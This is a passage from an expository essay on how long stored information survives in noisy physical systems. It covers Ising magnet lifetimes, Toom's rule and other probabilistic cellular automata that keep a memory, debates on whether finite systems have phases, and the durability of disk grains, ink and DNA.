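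The number of cells that could have influenced the region grows only as a power of $t$, while the first factor shrinks exponentially.

One example is a two-valued automaton on a square grid, where each cell responds only to its immediate neighbours. Its deterministic rule loses no information, so every configuration has exactly one predecessor. After each step, every cell flips with probability 5%. The distribution in which cells are independent fair coin tosses is then stationary, and $\kappa=0.1$. For a region of 100 by 100 cells, the bound implies that after 200 steps the probability of any event is within 0.008 of its value under that distribution. For a region of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, 220 steps are enough for the same accuracy.

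The deterministic rule in this example can be as intricate as we like, even though its long-run behaviour is trivial. Marcovici and Taati were partly interested in computers built from such rules, because an operation that loses no information need not give off heat. Their theorem implies that this kind of noise soon erases any data such a computer stores. They also prove that, in two or more dimensions, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a given automaton has an independent-cell stationary distribution.

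This is evidence for Claim B. Independent cells have no phase label, and the theorem shows that the dynamics cannot keep a readable memory of the start in any finite region by other means. Marcovici and Taati pose the general version as an open question. They ask whether a system with positive noise and a stationary Gibbs measure must approach, from every start, the set of Gibbs measures with the same conditional probabilities.

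### The lifetime of a finite magnet

Actual magnets are finite. On a finite grid above zero temperature, some sequence of updates leads from any configuration to any other, so the distribution converges to the single Boltzmann distribution, in which up and down are equally likely. A finite magnet therefore eventually loses its label. How long this takes depends on the energy needed to form a wall between up and down regions.

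The price per unit of wall is the surface tension $\tau$. *Geometric analysis of Ising models, Part III* (2025) defines it by comparing two boxes. Around one, all the outside spins are up. Around the other, they are up above the middle and down below it, which forces a wall across the box. Adding up the Boltzmann weights of all configurations gives a total $Z$ for each box, and for large boxes

$$\frac{Z_{\text{with wall}}}{Z_{\text{without}}}\approx e^{-\tau\times\text{area}}.$$

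In two dimensions, the "area" is the length of the wall. Joel Lebowitz and Charles-Edouard Pfister proved that $\tau$ is positive at exactly the temperatures at which the up and down phases coexist, so the phase label and the barrier that protects it exist at the same temperatures.

Tension depends on the direction of the wall, as the definition in *On the mixing time of the 2D stochastic Ising model* (2009) allows. For walls along the lines of a square grid, Onsager's solution of the model gives

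$$\tau = \frac{2J}{T}+\ln\tanh\frac{J}{T}.$$

The first term is the energy of a straight wall divided by the temperature. The second is negative and lowers the tension, because a wall that bends can take many routes. At $T=2J$ the two terms are $1$ and $-0.772$, so $\tau\approx 0.228$. At $T\approx 2.27J$ they cancel and the tension vanishes.

In a periodic grid, the left edge joins the right edge and the top joins the bottom. To go from mostly up to mostly down one spin at a time, the grid has to pass through configurations with about as many up spins as down. The most likely of these have a band of down spins running all the way round the grid, with a wall on each side. (Such bands can last a long time.) If the grid has side $L$, the two walls of length $L$ make these configurations less probable than the mostly up ones by a factor of about $e^{2\tau L}$.

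At equilibrium, the magnet cannot cross from up to down more often than it reaches this bottleneck. The up or down label therefore lasts about $e^{2\tau L}$ updates per spin, apart from a prefactor that changes only as a power of $L$. For a 100 by 100 grid at $T=2J$, the exponent is $2\times100\times0.228=45.6$, and the factor is about $6\times10^{19}$. If each spin updated a trillion times a second, the label would last about two years, ignoring the prefactor. Doubling the side squares the factor, which raises the lifetime to about $10^{20}$ years.

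| Temperature (J = 1) | Surface tension | Factor for side 100 | Factor for side 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | $10^{150}$ | $10^{1500}$ |
| 2 | 0.228 | $6\times10^{19}$ | $10^{198}$ |
| 2.2 | 0.055 | 60,000 | $5\times10^{47}$ |
| 2.26 | 0.007 | 4 | 2 million |

In the bottom row, the infinite grid still has two phases, but the smaller grid has almost no barrier between up and down. If a grid has free edges instead of periodic ones, one wall is enough to divide it, and the factor for side 100 at $T=2J$ falls to about $8\times10^9$.

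Mathematicians have also proved the exponential growth, which they usually state in terms of the spectral gap, the rate of the slowest relaxation towards equilibrium. *The spectral gap of the 2-D stochastic Ising model* credits Thomas with a proof for free borders in any dimension at low enough temperatures, and Cesi and colleagues with one for the whole cold regime in two dimensions. According to the same paper, Schonmann showed that the gap cannot shrink faster than exponentially in $L^{d-1}$, the size of a cross-section. In three dimensions, the exponent can therefore grow with the area of a wall but not with the volume of the magnet.

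*Critical Ising on the square lattice mixes in polynomial time* (2010) shows that at the critical temperature, the boundary between the regimes, the time to reach equilibrium grows only as a power of the grid's side length. So at zero field, Claim A holds in a strong form, because the label's lifetime grows exponentially with the side length at exactly the temperatures where distinct phases exist.

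### A small magnetic field

An outside field $h$ adds $-h\sum_i\sigma_i$ to the energy, which favours up spins if $h$ is positive. The up phase is then the only equilibrium phase, but a large cold magnet that starts out pointing down does not flip at once, because a large enough droplet of up spins must form first.

A square droplet of up spins with side $\ell$ has a wall of length $4\ell$, whose cost grows in proportion to $\ell$. The field's reward for turning the spins inside grows as $\ell^2$. With $m$ for the spontaneous magnetisation, the net cost divided by the temperature is

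$$F(\ell)=4\tau\ell-\frac{2mh}{T}\,\ell^2 .$$

It rises until $\ell=\tau T/(mh)$, then falls. Smaller droplets usually shrink, and larger ones usually grow until they fill the magnet. The barrier, which is the value at the peak, is $2\tau^2T/(mh)$. For $T=2$, where $\tau=0.228$ and $m=0.911$, the critical side is about $0.5/h$ and the barrier is about $0.23/h$. A rounder droplet would have a slightly lower barrier, but the dependence on $h$ would be the same.

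In a very large magnet, a critical droplet that forms elsewhere can spread to a given spin before one forms around it. Droplets that could reach the spin within a time $t$ have an area proportional to $t^2$ and a time $t$ in which to form. This gives about $t^3$ opportunities, each with a chance of about $e^{-0.23/h}$. The waiting time is therefore about $e^{0.23/(3h)}$, or $e^{0.076/h}$. This is about 2,000 units of time at $h=0.01$ and about $10^{33}$ at $h=0.001$.

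*Renormalization for Robust Memory without Synchronization* (Chakraborty and Lee, 2026) gives the general form of this decay time in two dimensions as $e^{C/h}$, where $C$ depends on the temperature. It adds that $e^{-C/h}$ is smaller than every power of $h$ when $h$ is small, so an expansion in powers of the field would miss the decay however many terms it included.

The down state in an upward field is metastable, meaning that it lasts much longer than ordinary relaxation takes, but not forever. Making the magnet larger extends this lifetime only up to a point. At $h=0.001$ the critical droplet has a side of about 500, so it cannot fit in a grid of side 100, and walls across the whole grid still largely determine the lifetime. Once the grid is much larger than the droplet, the lifetime no longer depends on the grid's size. Chakraborty and Lee note that, at any fixed positive field, the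 slowest relaxation time of an Ising magnet with free borders stays bounded as the magnet grows. They contrast this with certain rules that never reach equilibrium and keep both phases even under a bias.

Claim A holds only because of how we define a phase. When the field points up, only the up phase exists, so a magnet pointing down has no phase label to lose when it eventually reverses. But this definition also means that an equilibrium magnet can have two labels with unlimited lifetimes only if the field is exactly zero.

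### Whether finite systems have phases at all

A more basic objection is that every actual magnet is finite, so by the strict definition it does not have multiple phases or a label to distinguish them. Tail observables do not help, because on a finite grid, changing finitely many spins can mean changing all of them. On this view, any theorem that links lasting facts to phase labels is about systems that do not exist.

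Physicists argued about a similar point in quantum mechanics. A quantum particle can be in a superposition, a combination of states such as spin up and spin down. If a measuring device also obeys quantum mechanics, measuring the particle should put the device into a superposition too, yet experimenters always find one outcome. In 1972 Klaus Hepp proposed treating the possible outcomes as distinct phases of an infinitely large device. In one of his models, which he credited to Sidney Coleman, a particle flies past an endless row of spins and flips each one it passes if its own spin is up, but none if its spin is down.

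In the limit of infinite time, the two resulting states of the row differ in infinitely many places. No measurement on finitely many spins can then reveal interference, the effect that distinguishes a superposition from a mixture. Such measurements give the same results as if the row were in one state or the other, with a probability for each, just as an unchecked magnet may be in the up phase or the down phase.

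John Bell replied in 1975 that the limit is never reached. At any actual time the particle has passed only finitely many spins, and a sufficiently complicated measurement on all of them would still detect the interference in full, even though the interference shown by any fixed measurement eventually becomes as small as we like. Bell concluded that the model does not explain why one outcome occurs.

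The magnet's label depends on the order of the limits in the same way. For any waiting time, a large enough grid at zero field will almost certainly keep its label, but any given grid will lose its label after a long enough wait. Bell's objection is nevertheless more damaging to Hepp than to Claim A. Hepp wanted to explain how a superposition gives way to a single outcome, and an outcome that is only approximately settled does not solve that problem. A classical magnet has a definite configuration at every moment, whatever we call its phase. Claim A only requires one feature of that configuration to last, and a very long finite time is enough.

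Philosophers of physics have mostly discussed phase transitions, the changes between regimes, but their arguments also apply to phase labels. In *Taking Thermodynamics Too Seriously* (2001), Craig Callender describes four statements that cannot all be true: real systems are finite, they have phase transitions, statistical mechanics describes those transitions, and a phase transition is a mathematical singularity, such as a jump, in a system's thermodynamic quantities. In any finite Ising magnet, these quantities vary smoothly with temperature, because $Z$ is a finite sum of smooth terms. Callender rejects the last statement. In his view, the singularity belongs to an idealised theory, and physicists shouldn't require it of real boiling water.

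Jeremy Butterfield argues in *Less is Different* (2011) that new behaviour which is exact only in the infinite limit can still appear in a weaker but recognisable form in finite systems. The lifetimes in the table fit this description. All are finite, but at $T=2J$ no experiment could distinguish the lifetime for a grid of side 1,000 from permanence.

John Norton's *Approximation and Idealization* (2012) separates two uses of a limit. An approximation describes the real system inexactly, while an idealisation is a second, imaginary system that stands in for it. As a sphere grows, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches zero. Zero is a good approximation of that ratio for a huge sphere, although no infinite sphere exists to have it. Norton holds that infinite limits in statistical physics can work this way. Peierls's bound is an example, because it holds in every finite box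 and can be used without assuming an infinite magnet.

Metastability lets us define labels for finite magnets directly. We can say that a grid is in the up state while its magnetisation is above one half. This definition is useful if a grid in that state settles into a steady pattern of fluctuations long before it leaves. Between settling and leaving, measurements on a patch of spins have almost the same statistics as they would under $\mu^+$. This period is very long at $T=2J$ and side 100. The exact threshold hardly matters, because the grid spends almost no time near zero magnetisation.

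This answer makes the label a matter of degree. The label depends on the period we care about. A configuration that is half up and half down has no label. At a temperature of 2.26, a grid of side 100 has no useful label, although the infinite grid does. No theorem gives the required width of the window.

The difficulty is greater for Claim B. If every slow state counted as a phase, B would mean little more than that long-lived facts are long-lived. Restricting B to states whose lifetimes grow without limit as the system gets larger avoids this, but it excludes metastable states such as diamond, which is less stable than graphite at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Even the bar magnet is a doubtful case, because the Earth's magnetic field slightly favours one of the magnet's two directions. A magnet that points the other way is therefore metastable, however many years it stays like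 that.

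## Local rules that keep a memory away from equilibrium

An equilibrium magnet has two phases only when the external field is exactly zero. Living bodies, flames and running computers last only while energy flows through them, so they are not at equilibrium and their parts need not follow reversible rules. Some irreversible local rules preserve a stored bit indefinitely, even when the noise favours one of its two values.

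Most of the known examples are probabilistic cellular automata. A group around Ilya Piatetski-Shapiro in Moscow began studying them in the early 1960s (Gács 2023, *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*). For some years, mathematicians considered the conjecture that such an automaton always loses all memory of its initial state if noise gives every possible next value of a cell a positive probability.

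### Toom's rule

To store one bit, an automaton can start with all its cells at 0 or all at 1. Noise will sometimes create an island of wrong cells, and the rule has to remove islands of every size. The obvious candidate is a majority vote among neighbours.

This fails in one dimension. Suppose each cell in a row takes the majority state of itself and its two neighbours, with occasional errors. Inside a long island, the majority rule returns isolated errors to the island's state, so only the two ends move. They move at random, so the island's length follows a random walk. It eventually reaches zero, but the average time is infinite, and other islands form in the meantime.

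On a square grid, a cell can also adopt the majority state among itself and its four neighbours. Without noise, a square island does not shrink, since even a corner cell shares its state with two neighbours and so is in a majority of three out of five. Gács reports that unbiased noise removes an island of side $n$ in about $n^2$ steps, so its border retreats at a speed of about $1/n$. Noise biased towards the island's state pushes the border outwards at a speed that does not depend on $n$. Large enough islands therefore grow, like droplets above the critical size in a magnet with an external field.

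Toom's rule sets each cell to the majority value among only three cells, namely the cell itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. Lake and Ro (2025) note in *Squeezing codes* that researchers other than Toom introduced and simulated the rule in 1969, and that Andrei Toom first proved in 1974 that it keeps a memory.

Without noise, a three-by-three island of 1s surrounded by 0s disappears in five steps. The north-eastern corner cell has 0s to its north and east, so it is outvoted and becomes 0. Every other cell of the island still has a 1 to its north or east, so it stays 1. At the next step, the two cells beside the missing corner have 0s on both of those sides, and they change too. The island loses one diagonal at each step, and its size falls from 9 cells to 8, 6, 3, 1 and 0. It can't spread west or south, because a cell just west of it has a 1 only to its east, a cell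 just south of it has a 1 only to its north, and both are outvoted two to one.

An island of any shape fits inside a right triangle with its right angle at the south-west. By the same reasoning, the triangle's legs shorten by one cell at every step, so the island disappears in a time proportional to its width. A majority vote treats 0 and 1 alike, so islands of 0s surrounded by 1s shrink in the same way.

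Because this speed does not fall as islands get larger, a small bias in the noise can slow the shrinking without reversing it. Lebowitz, Maes and Speer (1990) estimate the limit in *Statistical Mechanics of Probabilistic Cellular Automata*. Suppose that noise moves the western and southern sides of a triangular island outwards by $v$ cells per step. The same noise slows the diagonal side, so that it takes only $1-v$ cells per step off the legs. The legs then change by

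$$2v-(1-v)=3v-1$$

cells per step, and the island shrinks as long as $v$ is below one third. The estimate ignores the corners and most correlations between cells. In a simulation that Gács shows, 4% of updates fail, always in the island's favour, and the island still shrinks.

Toom's proof also covers many other two-state rules that are monotone, meaning that changing a neighbour from 0 to 1 never changes the result from 1 to 0. Such a rule is an eroder if, without noise, it removes every finite island of 1s. Some groups of neighbours force the result to be 0 whenever they are all 0. The rule is an eroder exactly when the smallest convex shapes around these groups have no point common to all of them. In Toom's rule, any two of the three voters form such a group. The shapes around the pairs are the three sides of a triangle, which have no common point, so the rule is an eroder. In the five-cell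 vote, any three voters form such a group, and every shape contains the centre, so the rule is not an eroder.

Toom then proved that every monotone two-state eroder keeps a background of 0s under weak enough noise. The errors may be biased and depend on one another, provided the chance of errors at any $k$ chosen places and times is at most $\varepsilon^k$. The proof extends Peierls's contour argument to space and time. It traces a wrong cell back to the earlier errors that caused it, and shows that as $k$ increases, the number of possible patterns of $k$ errors grows more slowly than their probability falls.

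In simulations of Toom's rule with unbiased errors, the memory lasts up to an error rate of about 9%, according to *Mathematical Examples of Space-Time Phases* (Diakonova and MacKay, 2010). The proofs cover only much lower rates.

### Histories as Gibbs measures

Toom's rule has no energy function whose Boltzmann distribution it approaches, so the definition of a phase from equilibrium physics does not apply to it directly. Lebowitz and colleagues explain how to apply it to whole histories instead. If we stack the successive states of a $d$-dimensional automaton, we get a single configuration in $d+1$ dimensions, with time as the extra one. Its probability is a product over all cells and times, which we can write as a Boltzmann weight:

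$$\prod_{x,t}p(\sigma_{x,t}\mid\text{neighbours at }t-1)=e^{-H},\qquad H=-\sum_{x,t}\log p(\sigma_{x,t}\mid\text{neighbours at }t-1).$$

For Toom's rule with an error rate of 5%, each correct update adds 0.05 to $H$ and each error adds 3.0, so one more error makes a history 19 times less likely. The energy is local, because changing one cell's value at one time affects only its own term and the terms of the three cells whose next updates depend on it.

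If every transition has positive probability, any stationary distribution of the automaton gives a Gibbs measure on histories. The two phases of Toom's rule on a two-dimensional grid thus correspond to two Gibbs measures in three dimensions. Conversely, every Gibbs measure that looks the same everywhere in space and time, or repeats periodically, comes from a stationary or periodic distribution of the automaton. Lebowitz and colleagues left open whether the converse holds for other Gibbs measures on a grid.

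Kimura, Ruszel and Spitoni (2019) prove a version of the correspondence for trees in *Ergodicity versus non-ergodicity for Probabilistic Cellular Automata on rooted trees*, and give an example that we can solve by hand. Each cell copies the majority of its three children, with an error rate of $\varepsilon$. Different children never share descendants, so if the cells start out independent, they stay independent. If the average value of a cell is $m$, with values of $+1$ and $-1$, its average after one step is

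$$m'=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\frac{3m-m^3}{2}.$$

Near $m=0$, each step multiplies a small imbalance by $1.5(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is greater than one exactly when $\varepsilon<1/6$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, a tree that starts with all cells up settles at $m\approx0.71$, so about 85% of its cells are up at any later time. Above $\varepsilon=5/6$ the automaton also keeps a memory, but the majority switches between up and down at every step.

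The free energy is a thermodynamic quantity proportional to $\log Z$. Under the correspondence, an automaton's $Z$ equals one apart from effects at the border, because the probabilities of a cell's next values always add up to one. Lebowitz and colleagues conclude that the free energy per site is zero at every noise level and stays smooth even where the number of phases changes. Callender's puzzle concerned finite systems, but here even an infinite system with several phases has no singularity in its free energy.

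In the three-dimensional picture, the memory in Toom's rule is robust against small changes in the local rule but not against arbitrary changes in the space-time energy. Adding a magnetic field to that energy would leave only one phase. A small change in the automaton's error rates can't have this effect, because each cell's probabilities must still add up to one, which restricts how the energy can change.

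Lebowitz and colleagues compare two automata in which every cell applies the same formula to three neighbours at the corners of a triangle. In Domany's automaton, the triangles alternate direction at each step. In the other, they always point the same way, as in Toom's rule. Without bias, both automata have the same up and down stationary distributions, which are those of an equilibrium Ising magnet. With a bias added to the formula, Domany's automaton has one phase, while the Toom version still has two. The statistics of a single moment are therefore not enough to determine whether a memory is robust.

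### Space-time phases

Robert MacKay proposed defining phases in terms of histories, without an energy function. A space-time phase is a probability distribution over histories that we obtain by starting the system further and further back in the past. In his slides *What is Emergence?*, MacKay gives the example of climate, a distribution over histories compatible with the laws of weather. As at equilibrium, the basic phases are the extremal ones.

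Some systems have several space-time phases for a trivial reason, such as that no cell ever changes. MacKay excludes these cases by requiring the system to be indecomposable. This means that there is some distance $D$ such that any possible histories of two patches of space-time at least $D$ apart can occur together. An automaton in which every transition has positive probability is indecomposable, because every history is possible. MacKay calls a system strongly emergent if it is indecomposable and has more than one space-time phase. The two-dimensional Ising magnet and Toom's rule are both strongly emergent.

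Space-time phases can oscillate. Diakonova and MacKay consider Toom's rule with an error rate near one, so cells almost always take the value opposite to the majority. Each phase then alternates between mostly up and mostly down, and the phase label specifies which of the two occurs at even times. They also show that if the three voters form a larger triangle, space-time splits into $n$ separate lattices, where $n$ is twice the triangle's area. Each lattice has its own two phases, so there are at least $2^n$ phases in total, and these survive if weak influences connect the lattices.

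A memory of this kind can also support computation. In 1988, Gács and John Reif built a three-dimensional automaton that reliably simulates any one-dimensional automaton despite noise. It stores each symbol in a whole plane of identical cells. At every step it first applies Toom's rule within each plane to repair errors, and then applies the simulated rule along the lines that cross the planes. For a computation with $S$ symbols and $T$ steps, planes with sides of order $\log(ST)$ are large enough. The lasting facts in such a system include every symbol of the computation, and the program determines how they change.

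### Robust memories beyond Toom's rule

For decades, researchers knew of almost no simple robust memories besides Toom's rule and its close relatives. Pajouheshgar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) searched for others in *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata*. They required a memory to survive throughout some range of noise strengths and biases, so that it would not need an exact balance.

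They first proved a theorem about majority votes among some of the nine cells in a three-by-three block. If all cells update together, the vote gives a robust memory exactly when no half-turn about a grid point maps the set of voters onto itself. The five-cell vote fails this test. Toom's rule passes it, as does their rule A, whose voters are the neighbours to the north, north-east, east, south and west.

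In simulations with unbiased noise and cells that update at random times, rule A kept its memory up to a noise strength of about 26%, compared with about 14% for Toom's rule. The noise replaces a cell's value with a random one, which is right half the time, so these thresholds correspond to error rates of about 13% and 7%. When all the noise favours one value, rule A's threshold falls to about 4%, but an equilibrium magnet has no positive threshold for biased noise in the limit of large size.

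A three-by-three block has 512 possible patterns, so there are $2^{512}$ possible rules, of which majority votes are only a few. Randomly chosen rules almost never keep a memory, so Pajouheshgar and colleagues represented the rule by a small neural network and trained it to erase large islands despite noise. They then converted the trained network into an ordinary two-valued rule. Of 1,000 training runs, 37 produced rules that kept a robust memory in simulation. None of these rules was a majority vote, and none treated up and down alike. A lasting label therefore does not require its values to be symmetric or finely balanced.

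Rule A and two of the learned rules, B and C, tolerate random changes to their tables well. At least about 50 of the 512 entries have to change before the chance of keeping the memory falls below one half. This test used no noise and only checked whether the altered rule still shrank islands of both kinds.

Rule D, one of the 37 rules, keeps a memory only when there is noise. Without noise, small islands of down cells in an up background never disappear, so the rule has a vast number of frozen states. Under unbiased noise, the islands join up and the system ends up mostly down from any starting state. Moderate noise with a slight bias towards up breaks up the islands before they can join, and then both the mostly-up and the mostly-down states last.

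Mean-field theory, a common approximation in physics, treats neighbouring cells as independent. This was exactly right for the majority vote on a tree. But the approximation puts rule A's threshold at 47%, which is too high, and predicts no memory at any noise strength for rule D and two other learned rules. The memories of these three rules depend on correlations between cells that mean-field theory leaves out.

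### Squeezing, and doing without a clock

The learned rules can be hard to interpret. Lake and Ro designed a simpler family, which they call squeezing codes. In the version named R, a cell becomes up at even steps only if it and its north and south neighbours are all up. At odd steps, it becomes up if it or its east or west neighbour is up. Down cells therefore spread vertically and up cells horizontally.

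A down island in an up background becomes taller and narrower until its width is zero. If it starts six cells wide and two tall, its area goes from 12 cells to 24, 16, 24, 12, 16 and finally 0. Unlike Toom's rule, R can make the damage worse before repairing it. An up island in a down background becomes wider and flatter. R doesn't treat up and down alike, but swapping them and rotating the grid by 90 degrees gives the same rule shifted by one time step.

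Lake and Ro show that an Ising magnet can imitate R if an outside drive makes its field and its horizontal and vertical couplings oscillate together. In this version, the drive supplies the energy that sustains the memory.

The rule as described needs a clock that signals to all cells whether the current step is even or odd. This signal is global, so the system is not fully local. Without a clock, each cell updates at random times and applies one of the two operations at random. In Lake and Ro's simulations, R's threshold for unbiased noise then falls from about 15% to about 3%. Another squeezing code, T, has the same symmetries as Toom's rule and provably keeps a memory when all cells update together. But it fails if fewer than about 38% of the cells update at each step, because the borders of islands become disordered and the disorder spreads through the whole system.

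Lawrence Gray proved in 1999 that Toom's rule works without a clock, but his method doesn't cover R, in which the same surroundings can turn a cell up or down depending on the operation. Chakraborty and Lee gave the first proof for R in November 2026.

The proof starts from a row of up errors just below a row that is entirely down. Each vertical update in the row of errors removes an error, because the cell above is down. Each horizontal update can spread an error to a neighbour. If horizontal updates are less than about 1.65 times as frequent as vertical ones, the row clears. This exposes the next row, and the process repeats.

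To account for noise, Chakraborty and Lee divide space and time into large blocks and count a block as bad if it contains any error. On this scale, the random updates behave like a synchronised eroder with rare faults, so Toom's theorem applies. Both phases survive weak noise with any bias, as long as neither operation is more than about 1.65 times as frequent as the other. R loses its memory in three dimensions, but Chakraborty and Lee also introduce a rule that provably works in both two and three dimensions.

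### Memory in one dimension

Toom's geometric test shows why simple rules can't keep a memory on a line. To erode islands of 1s, a monotone rule needs two groups of neighbours, with a gap between them, that can each force a 0. Any group that can force a 1 must share a cell with each of these, since otherwise the neighbours could force both results at once. Every group that can force a 1 therefore spans the gap, so no two of these groups have a gap between them, and the rule can't erode islands of 0s. Gray proved that in one dimension, all noisy monotone rules with two states and nearest-neighbour votes forget their initial state.

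Gács nevertheless disproved the conjecture for one dimension in 1986 and published a longer construction in 2001. His automaton is not monotone, and each cell has very many states. It simulates a similar automaton with some built-in error correction, which simulates another, and so on without end, each level more reliable than the one below. The geometry of a line doesn't help correct errors, so all the error correction has to come from this hierarchy. According to Lake and Ro, the automaton is so complicated that even simulating it on a computer has proved prohibitively difficult.

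In equilibrium, a system on a line with finite-range interactions has only one phase. Gács's automaton shows that such a system can have more than one phase label out of equilibrium, and that a simple average may not reveal the label.

Marsan, Sablik and Törmä (2025) built on Gács's automaton in *A Perturbed Cellular Automaton with Two Phase Transitions for the Ergodicity*. They added a second layer of counters, each of which erases the memory cell beside it once per cycle. When noise is very rare, signals travel far along the line and synchronise long stretches of counters, which then erase their cells all at once. No information can cross these stretches. At a somewhat higher noise level, the counters fall out of step, and the erasures are scattered enough for Gács's automaton to repair them. At very high noise, the memory fails again. Marsan and colleagues proved all three cases, so lower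 noise does not always improve memory.

### One stationary distribution, but no forgetting

Jahnel and Köppl's cycling systems show that a memory does not require several stationary distributions. Chassaing and Mairesse (2018) give a short-range example in *A Non-Ergodic Probabilistic Cellular Automaton with a Unique Invariant Measure*. Each cell in a row of 0s and 1s copies its left neighbour if the two differ and takes a random value if they agree.

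The two alternating patterns, …0101… and …1010…, turn into each other at every step. Chassaing and Mairesse prove that an equal mixture of them is the only stationary distribution. They treat each pair of equal neighbours as a particle. At each step, a particle stays put or moves one place to the right, and two that meet annihilate each other, so the density of particles falls towards zero from any start. A row that starts in one alternating pattern will have that pattern at every even time.

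This automaton has two space-time phases, one for each pattern at even times, so MacKay's definition counts its memory correctly. But the automaton is decomposable. A long alternating stretch determines what the cells in its middle will do for a time proportional to its length, so no fixed distance $D$ makes two patches independent. The memory depends on transitions that never fail. An error that flips one cell creates two particles that wander until they meet, much like the ends of an island in the one-dimensional majority vote.

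Jahnel and Külske (2018) avoid this weakness in *A class of non-ergodic probabilistic cellular automata with unique invariant measure*. Each cell of their three-dimensional automaton holds a position on a clock face with a finite number of marks. At every step it either stays or moves forward by one mark, and every combination of such moves in a finite region has positive probability. The system has a continuous family of phases, labelled by an angle, and each step turns the angle by a fixed amount. If that amount is an irrational fraction of a full turn, the only stationary distribution that looks the same everywhere in space is the even mixture of all angles. The angle keeps turning forever, and its value at any step still depends on where it started.

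Distant cells have some influence in this example, though it falls off exponentially, so the example is not strictly local. Gács wrote in 2023 that he knew of no example with a finite neighbourhood larger than one cell and no forbidden transitions. Toom's rule with an error rate near one could be such an example. It is an open question whether the ordinary rule has any phases besides the up and down ones. If it has none, the alternating version has only one stationary distribution.

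### Discovery or definition

A space-time phase is a distribution that results from starting the system in the infinitely distant past. The system has more than one phase exactly when two starting states lead to different distributions. The link between memory and phases is therefore largely true by definition, and Claim A, that phase labels are long-lived, needs no further evidence.

Such phases do exist. Toom's theorem established this in two dimensions and Gács's construction in one, refuting the reasonable conjecture that noisy automata always forget. The definition does not help us recognise a memory, however. Georgii Kurdyumov showed that no algorithm can decide for every probabilistic cellular automaton whether it is ergodic, even if the only allowed probabilities are 0, 1/2 and 1.

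The correspondence with Gibbs measures adds to Claim B, that long-lived macroscopic facts are phase labels, by letting us apply the theorem on tail observables to histories. At equilibrium, the theorem did not involve time. For histories, it covers every fact that stays the same when we alter any finite part of the record, including any finite stretch of time. In an automaton with no forbidden transitions, a history's extremal Gibbs measure fixes all such facts. But disturbing a system, unlike altering a record, can also change everything that happens later, so we still need a result like Toom's to show that a fact survives disturbances.

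The theory also predicts how a finite system's memory lifetime changes with its size. A magnet that points against a weak field and a grid that runs R under biased noise may keep their bits equally long at one size, but the magnet's lifetime levels off as it grows. In Lake and Ro's simulations, the lifetime under R is consistent with exponential growth in the grid's side length, even when all the noise favours one value.

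## Lasting facts that are not phase labels

The theorem on tail observables is the best support for Claim B, that long-lived macroscopic facts are phase labels. But the theorem covers infinite systems at fixed settings, and most of the lasting facts people rely on, such as the text of a book, belong to finite objects. To test B on these facts, we have to find out why each one lasts.

### Quantities that the dynamics cannot change

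Gas in a sealed, perfectly insulated box keeps its total energy. When two molecules collide, one gains exactly as much energy as the other loses, so no collision changes the total. This holds as strictly for two molecules as for $10^{23}$.

If neighbouring spins in the Ising grid swap places instead of flipping, the number of up spins is conserved. A grid of a million spins that starts with 600,000 up keeps exactly 600,000 up forever, even at $T=5$, where only one phase exists. Under Glauber's rule at that temperature, the surplus of up spins would disappear within a few dozen updates per spin.

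On an infinite grid with swaps, every density of up spins has its own stationary distribution. These distributions are Gibbs measures for different outside fields, while a phase label distinguishes states at the same settings. The density is therefore not a phase label, though a defender of B might call it one. MacKay's space-time phases include one for each density, but his condition of indecomposability excludes such cases, at least if the cells update in steps, because a large region full of up spins cannot be full of down spins soon afterwards. The up spins first have to leave across the region's border, which takes longer the larger the region is.

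Conserved quantities and phase labels also withstand different disturbances. A cold magnet keeps its direction while it exchanges heat with its surroundings. If the gas exchanges heat, no barrier stops its energy from drifting to a new value.

### Records behind energy barriers

A hard disk stores data in tiny magnetic grains. The crystal structure of a grain favours one axis, and the grain's magnetisation can point either way along it. To reverse, the magnetisation has to turn through directions that cost energy. The barrier is $KV$, where $V$ is the grain's volume and $K$ is the cost per unit of volume. Heat supplies energy in random amounts of typical size $kT$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, and the grain's average lifetime is

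$$t = t_0\,e^{KV/kT}.$$

The attempt time $t_0$ is roughly the time between attempts to cross the barrier. Physicists have usually taken it to be one nanosecond. At $KV/kT=40$, the exponential is $2.35\times10^{17}$, so the lifetime is $2.35\times10^{8}$ seconds, or about 7 years.

| KV/kT | Average lifetime of a grain |
|---|---|
| 30 | 3 hours |
| 35 | 18 days |
| 40 | 7 years |
| 50 | 160,000 years |
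| 60 | 3.6 billion years |

Nobody had measured the attempt time $t_0$ until recently. Tohoku University's *First Actual Measurement of "Attempt Time" in Nanomagnets* (2026) reports a value of 4 to 11 nanoseconds. The researchers recorded how often nanomagnets reversed at room temperature, and varied the energy barrier by changing the magnets' size and an external magnetic field. The correction to $t_0$ makes little practical difference, because multiplying it by ten has the same effect as adding 2.3 to $KV/kT$.

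Weller and Moser (1999), in *Thermal effect limits in ultrahigh-density magnetic recording*, found in recording experiments that stored data begin to decay at a ratio of about 35. They estimated that the denser disks expected at the time would need a ratio of about 60 to store data for ten years. The margin is wide partly because grains differ in size. On a disk with an average ratio of 60, a grain with two-thirds of the average volume has a ratio of only 40 and lasts 7 years instead of 3.6 billion.

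These lifetimes do not depend on any large-system limit, and adding grains makes the record as a whole less durable. If a disk has a billion grains that each last 3.6 billion years on average, the first one reverses after about 3.6 years. A magnet's phase label, by contrast, lasts longer in a larger magnet. An infinite array of independent grains has only one Gibbs measure at any temperature above zero, so it has no phase label that could hold the data.

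Ink on paper lasts for a similar reason. Pigment lodges among the fibres, and moving or destroying it takes far more energy than heat at room temperature usually supplies. Each letter also contains enough pigment to stay legible after losing much of it. A text can outlive its paper if people copy it, but every copy can introduce errors that later copies inherit.

DNA shows both kinds of persistence. In dead tissue, only chemical bonds preserve the sequence. *DNA storage* gives a half-life at 25°C of 30 years for a fragment of 500 base pairs and 500 years for a fragment of 30. One break anywhere destroys a fragment, so its half-life is inversely proportional to its length. Cold slows the decay, and the predicted half-life of a 30-base-pair fragment in bone at −5°C is 158,000 years. Climate has the same effect in the field. *Ancient DNA preservation in the Caribbean* estimates that DNA decays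 there about 14 times as fast as in Greenland and Alaska.

Living cells copy their DNA and correct the copies. *Selective Inhibition of DNA Polymerase Proofreading* estimates that the copying enzymes alone would make about 120,000 errors each time a human cell copies its genome. Proofreading, in which the enzyme removes a mismatched letter, reduces this to about 1,300. After copying, mismatch repair corrects all but about one of the remaining errors.

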